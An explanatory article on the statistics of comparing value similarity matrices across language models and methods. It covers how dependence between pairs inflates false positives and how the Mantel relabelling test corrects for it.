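# Statistical inference when comparing value similarity matrices across models and methods

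## What is a value similarity matrix, and why are such matrices compared?

A value similarity matrix is a square table that records how similarly a language model represents different values. A value here is a named standard of conduct that a model can follow or violate, such as giving honest feedback on a weak poem or admitting that information may be out of date. Companies that build language models write these standards down in long documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and then train their models to follow them.

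Training a model on one value can disturb others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Training and testing a model on every combination of values is impractical, so researchers look for an easier way to predict these effects. If a model represents two values similarly before training, then training on one may also strengthen the other. A table of all the pairwise similarities therefore provides predictions that experiments can test. Other researchers build the same kind of table to find out whether different models organise values alike, or whether a model's organisation resembles the one psychologists have described in people.

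### From values to a matrix

To compute how similar two values are, researchers first represent each value as a vector, or list of numbers, called its value representation. The simplest method is to feed the value's written description to a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Other methods use activations, the numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes or generates text. For a persona vector, researchers collect responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, average the model's activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, but contrasts responses that express a value with responses that do not express it, rather than responses that oppose it. Averaging over many prompts should cancel the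 effects of individual prompts and leave what is specific to the value.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors x and y is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it.

An invented example with four values shows the arithmetic. Each value is represented by a vector of three numbers, although real representations have hundreds or thousands. The two honesty values are giving honest feedback, (2, 2, 1), and admitting uncertainty, (2, 1, 2). The two care values are acknowledging distress, (−1, 2, 2), and considering third parties, (−2, 2, 1). Each vector has length 3, so the cosine between any two is their dot product divided by 9. For the two honesty values it is (4 +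 2 + 2)/9, or 0.89.

| | Honest feedback | Admitting uncertainty | Acknowledging distress | Considering third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest feedback | 1 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 0.89 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Acknowledging distress | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Considering third parties | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1 |

The diagonal carries no information because every value is identical to itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. That leaves six distinct entries, one for each pair of different values. In general, n values give n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 66 values give 2,145.

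The measured similarity of two values depends on a choice about what to compare them against. Activations inside a language model tend to lie in a narrow cone, so any two vectors have a fairly high cosine whatever they represent. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models represent words, therefore subtracts the average vector from each vector before computing cosines. In the invented example, the same step would change the cosine between honest feedback and acknowledging distress from 0.44 to −0.94. The change is so large partly because the example has only four values.

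### Correlating two matrices

Vectors from different models cannot be compared number by number. In the models that Schiekiera and colleagues studied, an activation vector has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and even with equal lengths, the tenth number in one model would have no connection with the tenth in the other. Similarity matrices can be compared entry by entry because four values give a four-by-four table for any model, and the entry for a given pair is in the same place in each table.

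To compare two matrices, one writes the off-diagonal entries of each as a single column, in the same order of pairs, and correlates the columns. Suppose that a second, equally invented, matrix comes from another model:

| Pair | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Honest feedback, admitting uncertainty | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Honest feedback, acknowledging distress | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Honest feedback, considering third parties | 0.11 | 0.10 |
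| Admitting uncertainty, acknowledging distress | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Admitting uncertainty, considering third parties | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Acknowledging distress, considering third parties | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.75. The Spearman correlation, which is the same calculation on ranks, is 0.68. Spearman is more common when the two matrices have different units, such as cosines in one and changes in behaviour in the other. Both are matrix correlations. In *Congruence*, an encyclopedia entry on comparing configurations of points, Abdi (2022) calls the version for distance matrices the Mantel coefficient. Neuroscientists call the whole procedure representational similarity analysis.

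With six pairs, two unrelated matrices could produce a correlation of 0.75 by chance. To assess this possibility, statisticians start with a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the two matrices are unrelated. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. The false-positive rate is how often a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true, and for a sound test with this threshold it is 5%.

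A confidence interval is a range of values for the correlation, computed by a method that would capture the true correlation in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For the example, the textbook formulas give a p-value of about 0.08 and an interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.97, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a near-perfect one. Those formulas assume that the six entries are independent observations, which they are not. When that assumption fails, a test meant to reject true null hypotheses 5% of the time can reject them much more often.

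### What researchers compare

Some studies compare a model's matrix with Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, a psychological theory that predates language models. It arranges ten broad human motives, including power, tradition and benevolence, in a circle. Neighbouring motives are compatible and opposite ones conflict, so people who prize conformity tend not to prize self-direction. These motives are broader than the standards of conduct in a company's document, but a model's answers can still favour or disfavour them.

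In *Do LLs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) checked whether values correlate in model-written text as they do in people, and found that the match depended on how they prompted the model. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) instead used value vectors from inside the model, and compared a heatmap of their cosine similarities with Schwartz's groups of values. Vectors for values in the same group looked similar, but so did those for some values that the theory treats as opposed, such as security and self-direction. Inspecting a heatmap by eye can't establish how good the match is.

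*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix correlation instead of a visual comparison. Its first matrix is based on a version of the theory with 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart around the circle. The theoretical similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Even spacing is a simplification, but it gives a definite prediction for each of the 190 pairs. The second matrix contains the cosines between steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers towards a value. On the main model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the Spearman correlation between the two matrices ranged from 0.03 to 0.51, depending on how the researchers had made the vectors.

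A model's matrix can also be compared with one built from human data instead of the theory. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between two matrices over the same 385 personality traits, one built from millions of human ratings of fictional characters and the other from a model's activations. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) flattens and correlates two tables whose rows are ten values and whose columns are measures of behaviour, such as choices about charity. One table comes from human studies and the other from models told to imagine being a person who holds a given value.

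Two models can be compared without an outside standard. Both are given the same list of items, and a high correlation between their similarity matrices suggests that they arrange the items alike. The largest comparison so far, *From Stories to Features* (2026), concerns concepts in general and uses 536,130 pairwise cosines, from 1,036 concepts, across three models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) makes the same calculation for the 210 pairs among 21 emotions in twelve small models. It is harder to tell whether such agreement reflects a structure of values common to all models, since two models may agree because they were trained on similar text or because the same researchers wrote the prompts for both.

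The remaining comparison is between a representation and measured behaviour. A high correlation is useful in practice here because the representation is easier to measure than the behaviour. Schiekiera and colleagues made this comparison for 5,000 nouns in eight models. They had each model choose or produce related words over more than 17 million trials and used the responses to compute the similarity of each pair of nouns. They then correlated these similarities with cosines between the model's activations. Abootorabi and colleagues also measured how steering a model towards one value changes its answers on the 19 others. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to training. Their study is the main example below because it also compares models with one another and reports enough detail to examine the statistics.

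### How Liu and colleagues measured generalization

The values come from a published list of 211 tenets drawn from Anthropic's constitution. A language model checked whether each tenet describes one coherent trait, whether the trait would show in a single exchange, and whether an ordinary model could write a response that violates it without refusing. The last requirement excluded rules against helping with weapons of mass destruction, because models refuse to write responses that violate them. Of the 106 tenets that passed, the researchers dropped four as too specific to Claude or Anthropic and three because opposing examples were too hard to generate. Removing duplicates left 66 values, most of them about conduct in conversation, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary padding, and acknowledging signs of distress. Because the selection excluded some of the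 constitution's most serious rules, findings about the 66 values may not apply to those rules.

Liu and colleagues started with four base models, Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3-32B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B-A3B, which had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. They then used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers, and the researchers generated 5,000 examples for each of the 66 values. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a model is shown two answers to the same prompt and trained to make the preferred one more probable. The researchers took pairs of answers from six public collections of preference data and assigned each pair to only one value. They had enough data for 4,000 pairs on each of 49 values. Before DPO, they gave each base model general instruction training on 19,748 examples, after using a language model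 to screen out anything relevant to the 66 values. They trained a separate model for each value, so they needed 460 trained models in total.

The researchers used value conflict scenarios to test what each model had learned. Following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, they held that values show most clearly when challenged. In each scenario, the model can respond to a user's message in two ways, each supported by a different value. For example, a gardener who has read contradictory advice about pruning roses before a frost demands a plain yes or no. A confident answer would serve a value such as directness but neglect one such as admitting uncertainty.

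The 66 values form 2,145 pairs. Liu and colleagues removed 116 pairs whose descriptions were so similar (a cosine of 0.5 or more between sentence embeddings) that a real conflict would be hard to invent. They generated 20 scenarios for each of the remaining 2,029 pairs and kept the 11,188 scenarios that passed quality checks, an average of about 5.5 per pair. A language model then scored how well each response followed the values in its scenario.

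The average score on all scenarios that involve a value v₂ is a model's adherence to v₂, a number between 0 and 1. Call it a before training on another value v₁, and a′ afterwards. The steerability score, the effect of training on v₁ upon v₂, is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) when a′ ≥ a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a when a′ < a

The score therefore measures a gain as a fraction of the gap to perfect adherence, and a loss as a fraction of the initial adherence. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap and scores 0.5, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half the adherence and scores −0.5. An earlier version of the measure divided losses by 1 − a as well, which gave extreme scores when a model started near perfect adherence. A fall from 0.95 to 0.65 would have scored −6, compared with about −0.32 under the two-part formula. In one of the matrices, the new formula raised the lowest entry from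 −6.20 to −0.79, but the two versions of the matrix had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, so a rank-based analysis should depend little on which formula the researchers chose.

These scores fill a generalization matrix with 49 rows, one for each value that both training methods cover, and 66 columns, one for each value that the scenarios test. Each of the eight combinations of base model and training method has its own matrix. Averaged over values, training closed between 26% and 42% of the gap on the value a model was trained to follow, and had smaller effects on other values. A generalization matrix is not symmetric. For example, training on honest feedback may increase admitting uncertainty more than training on admitting uncertainty increases honest feedback. A similarity matrix, such as a table of cosines, has only one number for both directions, so it cannot match the behaviour perfectly.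 Liu and colleagues estimated the limit by correlating each generalization matrix with a symmetrised copy of itself, and got values from 0.86 to 0.92.

They tested five kinds of value representation as predictors. The first is the sentence embedding of a value's description. The other four use responses that the base model wrote, some supporting the value and some opposing it. For the behavioural embedding, the researchers embedded both sets of responses with the same sentence-embedding model and averaged the differences. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets. For weight steering, they fine-tuned the model once towards the supporting responses and once towards the opposing ones, then took the difference between the resulting weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. The gradient representation is an estimate of the direction in which the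 activations would move at the start of DPO training on these responses. All five count as predictions because none uses the training data or the test scenarios. For each representation, the researchers computed the cosine between every pair of values, then the Spearman correlation between these cosines and the off-diagonal entries of the generalization matrix.

The study also uses a longer list of 266 values from *Values in the Wild* (2025), which analyzed the values Claude expressed in real conversations and sorted them into five broad categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Liu and colleagues computed persona vectors for these values without training any models on them, grouped the vectors into their own taxonomy, and compared the resulting similarity matrices between two models.

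In the main results, matrices from the best activation-based methods correlate with the generalization matrix at 0.45, and those from descriptions correlate with it at 0.05. The persona-vector matrices of different models and training set-ups correlate with each other at about 0.84 on average.

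## Why are the entries of a matrix not independent observations?

Two observations are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other. The entries of a value similarity matrix are not independent, because each value appears in many pairs. The 66 values that Liu and colleagues studied form 2,145 pairs, and each value belongs to 65 of them. If the vector for one value is unusual, perhaps because the value is very general or the example responses for it were poor, all 65 of its cosines shift together.

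In a matrix of 66 values, the pair of giving honest feedback and admitting uncertainty shares a value with 128 other pairs, 64 that include honest feedback and 64 that include admitting uncertainty. With n values, each pair shares a value with 2(n − 2) others. Tabord-Meehan (2017) notes in *Inference with Dyadic Data* that 25 units form 300 pairs, each of which can correlate with at most 46 others.

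Each of the 2,145 pairs overlaps with 128 others. That is only 6% of the total, but it adds up to 137,280 overlapping combinations. Even weak correlations within these combinations can matter, because they accumulate in a statistic that sums all the entries.

The same problem arises wherever researchers measure pairs of things. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* uses a matrix of almost the same size, which contains correlations between the brain recordings of 67 participants. Each recording is used in 66 of the correlations, so the statistical model includes a separate effect for each participant.

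### The additive model

The simplest model of this dependence divides each entry into three parts:

a_ij = u_i + u_j + e_ij

Here a_ij is the similarity of values i and j, minus the average of all entries. The value effect u_i raises or lowers every entry that involves value i. For example, giving accurate overall impressions might resemble most other values, and fixing only the code that a user asked about might resemble few. The remainder e_ij is specific to the pair and includes both real resemblance and measurement error. The model treats the value effects and the remainders as independent random draws, with variances var(u) and var(e).

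Now take two pairs that share a value: honest feedback with admitting uncertainty, and honest feedback with acknowledging distress. The only component they have in common is the effect of honest feedback, so their covariance is var(u). A single entry contains two value effects and a remainder, so its variance is 2var(u) + var(e). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between pairs that share a value:

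r_A = var(u) / (2var(u) + var(e))

This correlation is at most one half because, even if the remainders were all zero, half of each entry's variance would come from the value that its pair does not share with the other.

*Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations, Part III* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for similarities between people's brain activity. It also gives a lower limit of −1/(2(n − 2)) for the correlation between two entries that share a unit. This limit doesn't require the additive model, but it assumes that all such correlations are equal and that entries with no shared unit are uncorrelated. For 66 values the limit is −0.008, so under those assumptions any sizeable correlation must be positive.

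Geneticists use the additive model for distances between populations. *Genetic connectivity of wolverines in western North America* models the part of each distance that its predictors don't explain as the sum of an effect for each of the two populations and an error. *Developing approaches for linear mixed modeling in landscape genetics* estimates the correlation between pairs that share a population from the data.

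### What the dependence costs

Suppose first that a researcher wants only the average similarity of all values. If the N entries were independent, the variance of their mean would be the variance of one entry divided by N. With dependence, each entry also has a covariance with 2(n − 2) others, which multiplies the variance of the mean by

1 + 2(n − 2)r_A

For 66 values and r_A = 0.3, the factor is 39.4. The average of the 2,145 entries is then about as precise as an average of 54 independent entries, which is fewer than the number of values.

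A matrix correlation suffers less. It is roughly the average, over all pairs, of an entry from matrix A multiplied by the corresponding entry from matrix B, once both sets of entries have mean 0 and variance 1. If the matrices are unrelated, the products for two pairs that share a value correlate at r_A · r_B. Dependence therefore multiplies the variance of the matrix correlation by about

1 + 2(n − 2)r_A·r_B

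The formula is approximate because it leaves out the error in estimating the means and variances. For a Spearman correlation, r_A and r_B refer to the ranks of the entries.

With n = 66 and r_A = r_B = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 128 × 0.09, or about 12.5. Dividing 2,145 by 12.5 gives an effective sample size of about 171 independent pairs. The standard deviation of the correlation between two unrelated matrices is then 0.076, whereas the textbook formula gives 0.022. A test using the textbook formula rejects the null hypothesis whenever the correlation is more than 0.042 from zero. That threshold is about half of the true standard deviation, so the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis for 58% of unrelated pairs of matrices.

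The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, chosen for illustration. The table shows how much depends on it:

| r_A and r_B | Variance factor | Effective number of pairs | Standard deviation of the correlation | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,145 | 0.022 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 941 | 0.033 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 350 | 0.053 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 12.5 | 171 | 0.076 | 58% |
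| 0.4 | 21.5 | 100 | 0.100 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 65 | 0.124 | 73% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly quadruples the false-positive rate. In simulations by Dekker and Krause, tests with a normal reference distribution rejected true null hypotheses up to 96% of the time.

In the bottom row, the entries consist only of value effects, so each matrix is a list of 66 numbers written out as 2,145 pairwise sums. Correlating the two matrices gives exactly the same result as correlating the two lists, so the result is only as precise as a correlation between 66 ordinary observations.

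*Dyadic data analysis with amen* (Hoff, 2015) analyzes trade among 30 large economies, and its variance estimates imply that two export flows from the same country correlate at about 0.35. Trade is a poor guide to language models, but the example shows that a correlation of 0.3 is not extreme for data on pairs. To estimate r_A from a value similarity matrix, one can average the products of deviations over all pairs of entries that share a value, then divide by the variance of the entries.

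The factor contains the product r_A·r_B, so it is 1 if either correlation is zero, and dependence in one matrix does no harm by itself. The theoretical matrix that Abootorabi and colleagues built from 20 evenly spaced values on Schwartz's circle is an example. Every row contains the same cosines in a different order, so all values have the same average similarity to the rest. The matrix therefore has no value effects that those of the steering vectors could match by chance.

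The textbook test gets worse as the matrix grows. With both correlations still at 0.3, its false-positive rate is 34% for 20 values and 89% for 1,036 concepts, the number in *From Stories to Features*. The 536,130 pairs in that study would carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, n, while the effective number of pairs grows only in proportion to n. Bravo, Li and Li (2026) prove a similar result for a different statistic in *Nonparametric Dyadic Quantile Regression*. There, n units give n(n − 1) directed outcomes, but the effective sample size is n unless the dependence between outcomes vanishes.

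Treating entries as independent can also make the standard errors in a regression too small. When Hoff treated trade flows as independent, the standard error for the effect of an exporter's GDP was 0.024. When he allowed for country effects and for the link between trade in the two directions, it rose to 0.151, about six times as large.

Some researchers knew that their entries were not independent and used ordinary tests anyway. Chen and colleagues describe neuroscience studies that applied t-tests to all pairs of participants. The studies justified this mainly by showing that scrambled data gave results close to the textbook distribution. But they scrambled the data by shifting the recordings by random amounts separately for each pair, which removed the dependence between pairs that share a participant. That dependence is what makes the t-tests unreliable on the real data.

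### Where the dependence in a similarity matrix comes from

Value effects can arise from the geometry of the vectors. Suppose that all the vectors have length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors is their dot product. Let m be the average vector, and let d_i be the difference between the vector for value i and this average. Then

cos(i, j) = m·m + m·d_i + m·d_j + d_i·d_j

The term m·m is the same for all pairs. Each of the next two terms is specific to one value, and the last is specific to the pair. This is the additive model again, with m·d_i as the value effect. In the invented example with four values, the cosine of 0.444 between honest feedback and acknowledging distress splits into 0.597 for the common direction, 0.014 and 0.097 for the two value effects, and −0.264 for the pair.

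Activations tend to share such a direction, so Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average vector. Persona vectors may share one too, even though each is a difference between two averages. If supporting responses are generally more careful or better written than opposing ones, every persona vector will include that contrast. Subtracting the average persona vector would remove most of the resulting value effects.

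The cosines in a similarity matrix are not independent, because the angles between any three vectors constrain one another. If honest feedback has a cosine of 0.9 with each of two other values, the cosine between those two must be at least 0.62. The constraint is stronger when the vectors vary mainly along a few dimensions. For instance, if the vectors for 66 values lay in a five-dimensional space, 254 numbers would determine all 2,145 cosines.

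The variance formula can miss this kind of dependence. For example, two matrices could each come from a random split of the 66 values into two camps, with an entry of 1 for values in the same camp and −1 for values in different camps. Pairs that share a value are then uncorrelated, so r_A and r_B are zero, and an ordinary 5% test has a false-positive rate close to 5%. However, if the two splits happen to agree more than usual, they agree on many pairs at once, so large correlations are much more common than under independence. A correlation with a one-in-a-million chance under the textbook formula occurs about once in 200 attempts.

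Tabord-Meehan considers a related case in which a shock to one unit raises its entries within its own group and lowers its entries with another group. Depending on the sizes of the groups, the variance of the total can grow as slowly as for independent data or as fast as under the additive model. Values may well behave like this, since a vector that moves towards the honesty values could easily move away from the care values.

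To capture such patterns, Hoff adds an inner-product term to the additive model. Each unit gets a short vector, and the entry for two units is higher when their vectors point the same way. This suits a table of cosines, since cosines are themselves inner products. Adding the term can change conclusions substantially. In the trade data, the estimated effect of belonging to the same intergovernmental organizations was −0.02 (standard error 0.03) under independence. Allowing for country effects and two-way links changed it to 0.89 (standard error 0.19), which would have suggested a strong relationship. *Dyadic data analysis with amen* reports an effect of 0.06 (standard error 0.07) when the model also includes the inner-product term.

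Near-duplicate values also create dependence. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates by hand, but their final list still separates substantive medical guidance, legal help and professional guidance, as well as discouraging excessive reliance and fostering independent judgment. If the vectors for medical and legal guidance are almost the same, their cosines with any third value will also be almost the same. The entry for medical guidance and honest feedback will then correlate with the entry for legal guidance and avoiding padding, although the additive model assumes zero correlation between pairs with no value in common. If the list consisted of 33 values that each appeared twice under different names, the matrix would contain only 528 distinct pairs of different values.

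Leaving 116 similar pairs out of the conflict scenarios does not solve this problem, because the values in those pairs and all of their entries stayed in the study.

### Dependence in a generalization matrix

A generalization matrix has different effects for rows and columns. Hoff describes the standard model for such data, which psychologists call the social relations model:

g_ij = p_i + q_j + e_ij

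Again, g_ij is measured from the overall average. The row effect p_i is how much training on value i changes adherence in general, and the column effect q_j is how readily adherence to value j changes. The model allows p_i and q_i to correlate, in case the values with the widest influence are also the easiest to shift. It also allows e_ij and e_ji, the remainders for the two directions of one pair, to correlate. In the trade data these two correlations were 0.98 and 0.86, so a country's exports and imports carried much of the same information.

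In the study by Liu and colleagues, each row comes from a single trained model, so the 3,185 off-diagonal entries of a matrix come from only 49 training runs. If one run changed its model more than usual, all 65 off-diagonal entries in its row would tend to be larger. Assigning each DPO preference pair to only one value removed one possible source of dependence between rows, but the rows still share a starting model and the same sources of data.

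All the scores in a column depend on the same baseline score, the adherence before training on any single value. Suppose that the true baseline adherence to a value is 0.60 and that training raises it to 0.70 in one model. The steerability score should be 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If the baseline is mismeasured as 0.63, the score becomes 0.07/0.37, or 0.19. The same error distorts the scores of the other 48 models in that column.

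The columns are linked because they share scenarios. A scenario that sets honest feedback against acknowledging distress counts towards adherence to both values, and a response that favours one usually neglects the other. Each value appears in about 339 of the 11,188 scenarios and is paired with any given other value in only five or six of them. The link between two given columns is therefore weak, but nearly all columns have such links. If the two scores for each response always added up to one, gains in a row would have to be matched by losses elsewhere in that row, after weighting each value by its number of scenarios.

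Comparing this matrix with a table of cosines uses some cosines twice, because the table has only one cosine for both directions of a pair. This happens for the 1,176 pairs in which both values have a trained model, so the matrix's 3,185 entries correspond to only 2,009 distinct cosines.

### Why more scenarios or seeds do not add values

Collecting more data would make an imprecise result more precise, but only by better measuring the same 66 values. Researchers could write 100 scenarios for each pair, which would make the adherence scores more accurate. They could also train several models on each value with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, to average out the peculiarities of individual training runs.

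Extra data would not reduce the chance that the value effects in two unrelated matrices happen to line up, and better measurement can make a chance alignment more visible. Suppose that both matrices follow the additive model with a correlation of 0.3 between pairs that share a value, and that extra data halve var(e) in one of them. In that matrix the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.375, because the value effects make up a larger share of the variance. The variance factor rises from 12.5 to 15.4, and the standard deviation of the chance correlation rises from 0.076 to 0.085. Extra data are still worth having, since noise also hides real relationships. But an analysis that counts each new scenario or seed as an independent observation will overstate its precision even more.

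Statistical inference is still useful even though the 66 values are arguably not a sample, since Liu and colleagues kept every tenet that passed their filters. Bravo and colleagues face the same problem with data on countries, and suggest treating the uncertainty as uncertainty about the process that generated the network. For values, this means asking whether the same relationship would appear among other values that a company might have written down. Even someone interested only in these 66 would want to know whether a correlation is stronger than an accidental match between two sets of value effects would produce, and 66 values provide limited evidence for deciding that.

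Increasing the effective sample size requires studying more values that differ from those already in the matrix. Under the assumptions above, going from 66 to 132 values would raise the effective number of pairs from 171 to about 354 and lower the standard deviation from 0.076 to 0.053. For a generalization matrix with a row for every value, doubling the number of values would also double the number of models to train.

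## How does the Mantel test work, and what does it test?

The Mantel test allows for dependence between entries by shuffling the names of the values in one matrix without rearranging its entries. Nathan Mantel published it in 1967 to detect disease clusters. If a disease is infectious or has a local cause, people who live near one another should tend to fall ill at about the same time. Each pair of patients has a distance in space and a distance in time, so the data form two matrices. Their entries are dependent in the same way as those of a value similarity matrix, because one patient's location affects all of that patient's distances in space. A patient in a remote village, for example, is far from everybody else.

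As *Mantel's Test Example* explains, Mantel multiplied the two distances for each pair of patients and added up the products. He also derived an approximate variance for this sum, but researchers now usually find the sum's distribution by shuffling, which according to *Mantel’s method* amounts to scrambling the dates of illness across the places.

Hubert and Schultz presented the idea in 1976 as a general strategy for comparing matrices, under the name quadratic assignment. The name comes from the operations research problem of assigning factories to sites to minimize the sum of flows multiplied by distances. The test uses the same kind of sum, but it ranks the actual assignment of names among random ones instead of searching for the best assignment.

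### The procedure

To test whether two matrices A and B over the same n values are related, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Compute the matrix correlation between A and B.
2. Put the names of the values in a random order, and reorder both the rows and the columns of A to match. Leave B alone.
3. Compute the correlation between the relabelled A and B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999. Call this number m.
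5. Count the relabellings whose correlation is at least as high as the original one. Call this number b. The one-sided p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

For a two-sided test, b is the number of relabellings whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the original. Relabelling does not change the mean or spread of A's entries, so Mantel's sum of products puts the relabellings in the same order as the correlation and gives the same one-sided p-value. For a Spearman correlation, the researcher ranks the entries once and then rearranges those ranks for each relabelling.

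If π is the random order, the entry for values i and j becomes a_π(i)π(j). Simpson's *QAP* gives an example with four units, in which positions 1 to 4 receive the data of units 3, 2, 4 and 1, respectively. The off-diagonal entries in the first row are then the old entries (3, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 1), which still belong to unit 3.

### Why the rows and columns must move together

Suppose a relabelling gives the name "avoiding unnecessary padding" to the data for honest feedback. All 65 cosines for honest feedback move together, so if they were unusually high before, they still are. The relabelled matrix describes the same vectors at the same angles, including any near-duplicates or opposing groups, but under different names. The relabelled correlations therefore show how well two matrices with these internal structures match when their names are unrelated. The researcher doesn't have to choose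 a model of the dependence, such as the additive model, or estimate its variances.

Shuffling the 2,145 entries of a 66-value matrix individually would scatter the cosines for honest feedback across the table. It would also tend to create tables that no set of vectors could produce, such as one where two values are both very close to a third but opposed to each other. Although this method looks like a permutation test, it removes the value effects and so understates the spread of chance correlations, as the textbook formula does. Relabelling the rows and columns together gives approximately the right spread.

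Simpson compared ordinary regression with joint relabelling on simulated 25-by-25 matrices. The two variables were unrelated, but entries in the same row or column were fairly strongly correlated. Ordinary regression gave a p-value below 0.05 in about 42% of the simulations. Under joint relabelling, the original coefficients were spread evenly over the percentiles, as they should be when there is no relationship.

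### An example with four values

The whole test can be worked by hand for four values. Value 1 is giving honest feedback, 2 is admitting uncertainty, 3 is acknowledging distress and 4 is considering third parties. The similarities below are invented for this example and ranked from 1 (least similar pair) to 6 (most similar).

| Pair | Rank in A | Rank in B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
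| 3 and 4 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The products add up to 89. Perfect agreement would give 91, the sum of the squares from 1 to 6. Four of the ranks differ by 1 and the other two agree, so the squared differences add up to 4 and Spearman's correlation is

1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35) = 0.886

If the six pairs were independent, all 720 orders of A's ranks would be equally likely. Twelve of them give a sum of at least 89: the order that matches B perfectly, five that swap one pair of neighbouring ranks, and six that swap two separate pairs of neighbours. The one-sided p-value would be 12/720, or 0.017, and most researchers would call the result significant.

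Four names, however, have only 24 orders. Exchanging the names of values 1 and 2, for example, leaves the entries for pairs 12 and 34 in place, but swaps the entry for 13 with that for 23, and the entry for 14 with that for 24. The sum becomes 30 + 30 + 8 + 3 + 2 + 12, or 85. The 24 relabellings give these results:

| Sum of products | Spearman correlation | Number of relabellings |
|---|---|---|
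| 91 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 89 | 0.89 | 2, including the original |
| 85 | 0.66 | 2 |
| 83 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 81 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 73 | −0.03 | 1 |
| 71 | −0.14 | 4 |
| 67 | −0.37 | 6 |
| 65 | −0.49 | 3 |
| 63 | −0.60 | 2 |

Three of the 24 orders give 89 or more, so the p-value is 3/24, or 0.125. Neither number needs 1 added to it, because the 24 already include the original order. One of the three reverses the names and makes A identical to B.

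The p-values differ so much because of the two highest entries in each matrix. In A, they belong to pairs 12 and 34, which have no value in common, and the same is true in B. Four values can form two such pairs in only three ways, so a random relabelling has a one in three chance of placing A's top two entries on B's top two. Shuffling single entries would have a one in 15 chance. All eight relabellings that line up the top entries have sums of at least 81, and none of the others exceeds 73. Most of the high correlation therefore comes from this one alignment, which could easily happen by chance.

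With four values, the p-value cannot fall below 1/24 (0.042), however well the matrices agree. The minimum is 1/6 with three values and 1/120 with five. It is higher when some relabellings leave a matrix unchanged. If a theory spaced four values evenly around a circle, eight of the 24 orders would only rotate or reflect the circle, and the p-value could not fall below 1/3. For larger matrices the minimum is negligible. The circle of 20 values that Abootorabi and colleagues used has 40 such orders out of 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

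### The p-value from a random sample of relabellings

Sixty-six values can be relabelled in about 5 × 10⁹² ways, so researchers draw a random sample of relabellings. Many then report the p-value as b/m, the share of sampled relabellings that give a correlation at least as high as the original. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this p-value is too small.

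Their argument starts with q, the share of all possible relabellings whose correlation would exceed the original. Ignoring ties, q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Given q, the count b has a binomial distribution with m draws and success probability q. Averaging over all values of q makes every count from 0 to m equally likely, with probability 1/(m + 1). A count of b or lower therefore has probability (b + 1)/(m + 1), which is the correct p-value. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that the same number comes from adding the original order to the random ones and taking the share of this enlarged set with a correlation at least as high as the original.

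The error is usually small for a single test. Rejecting the null hypothesis when b/m is at most 0.05 gives a false-positive rate of 5.9% with 100 relabellings and 5.1% with 1,000. The error matters more when researchers run many tests, because b/m can be exactly zero, which is below any significance threshold. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them.

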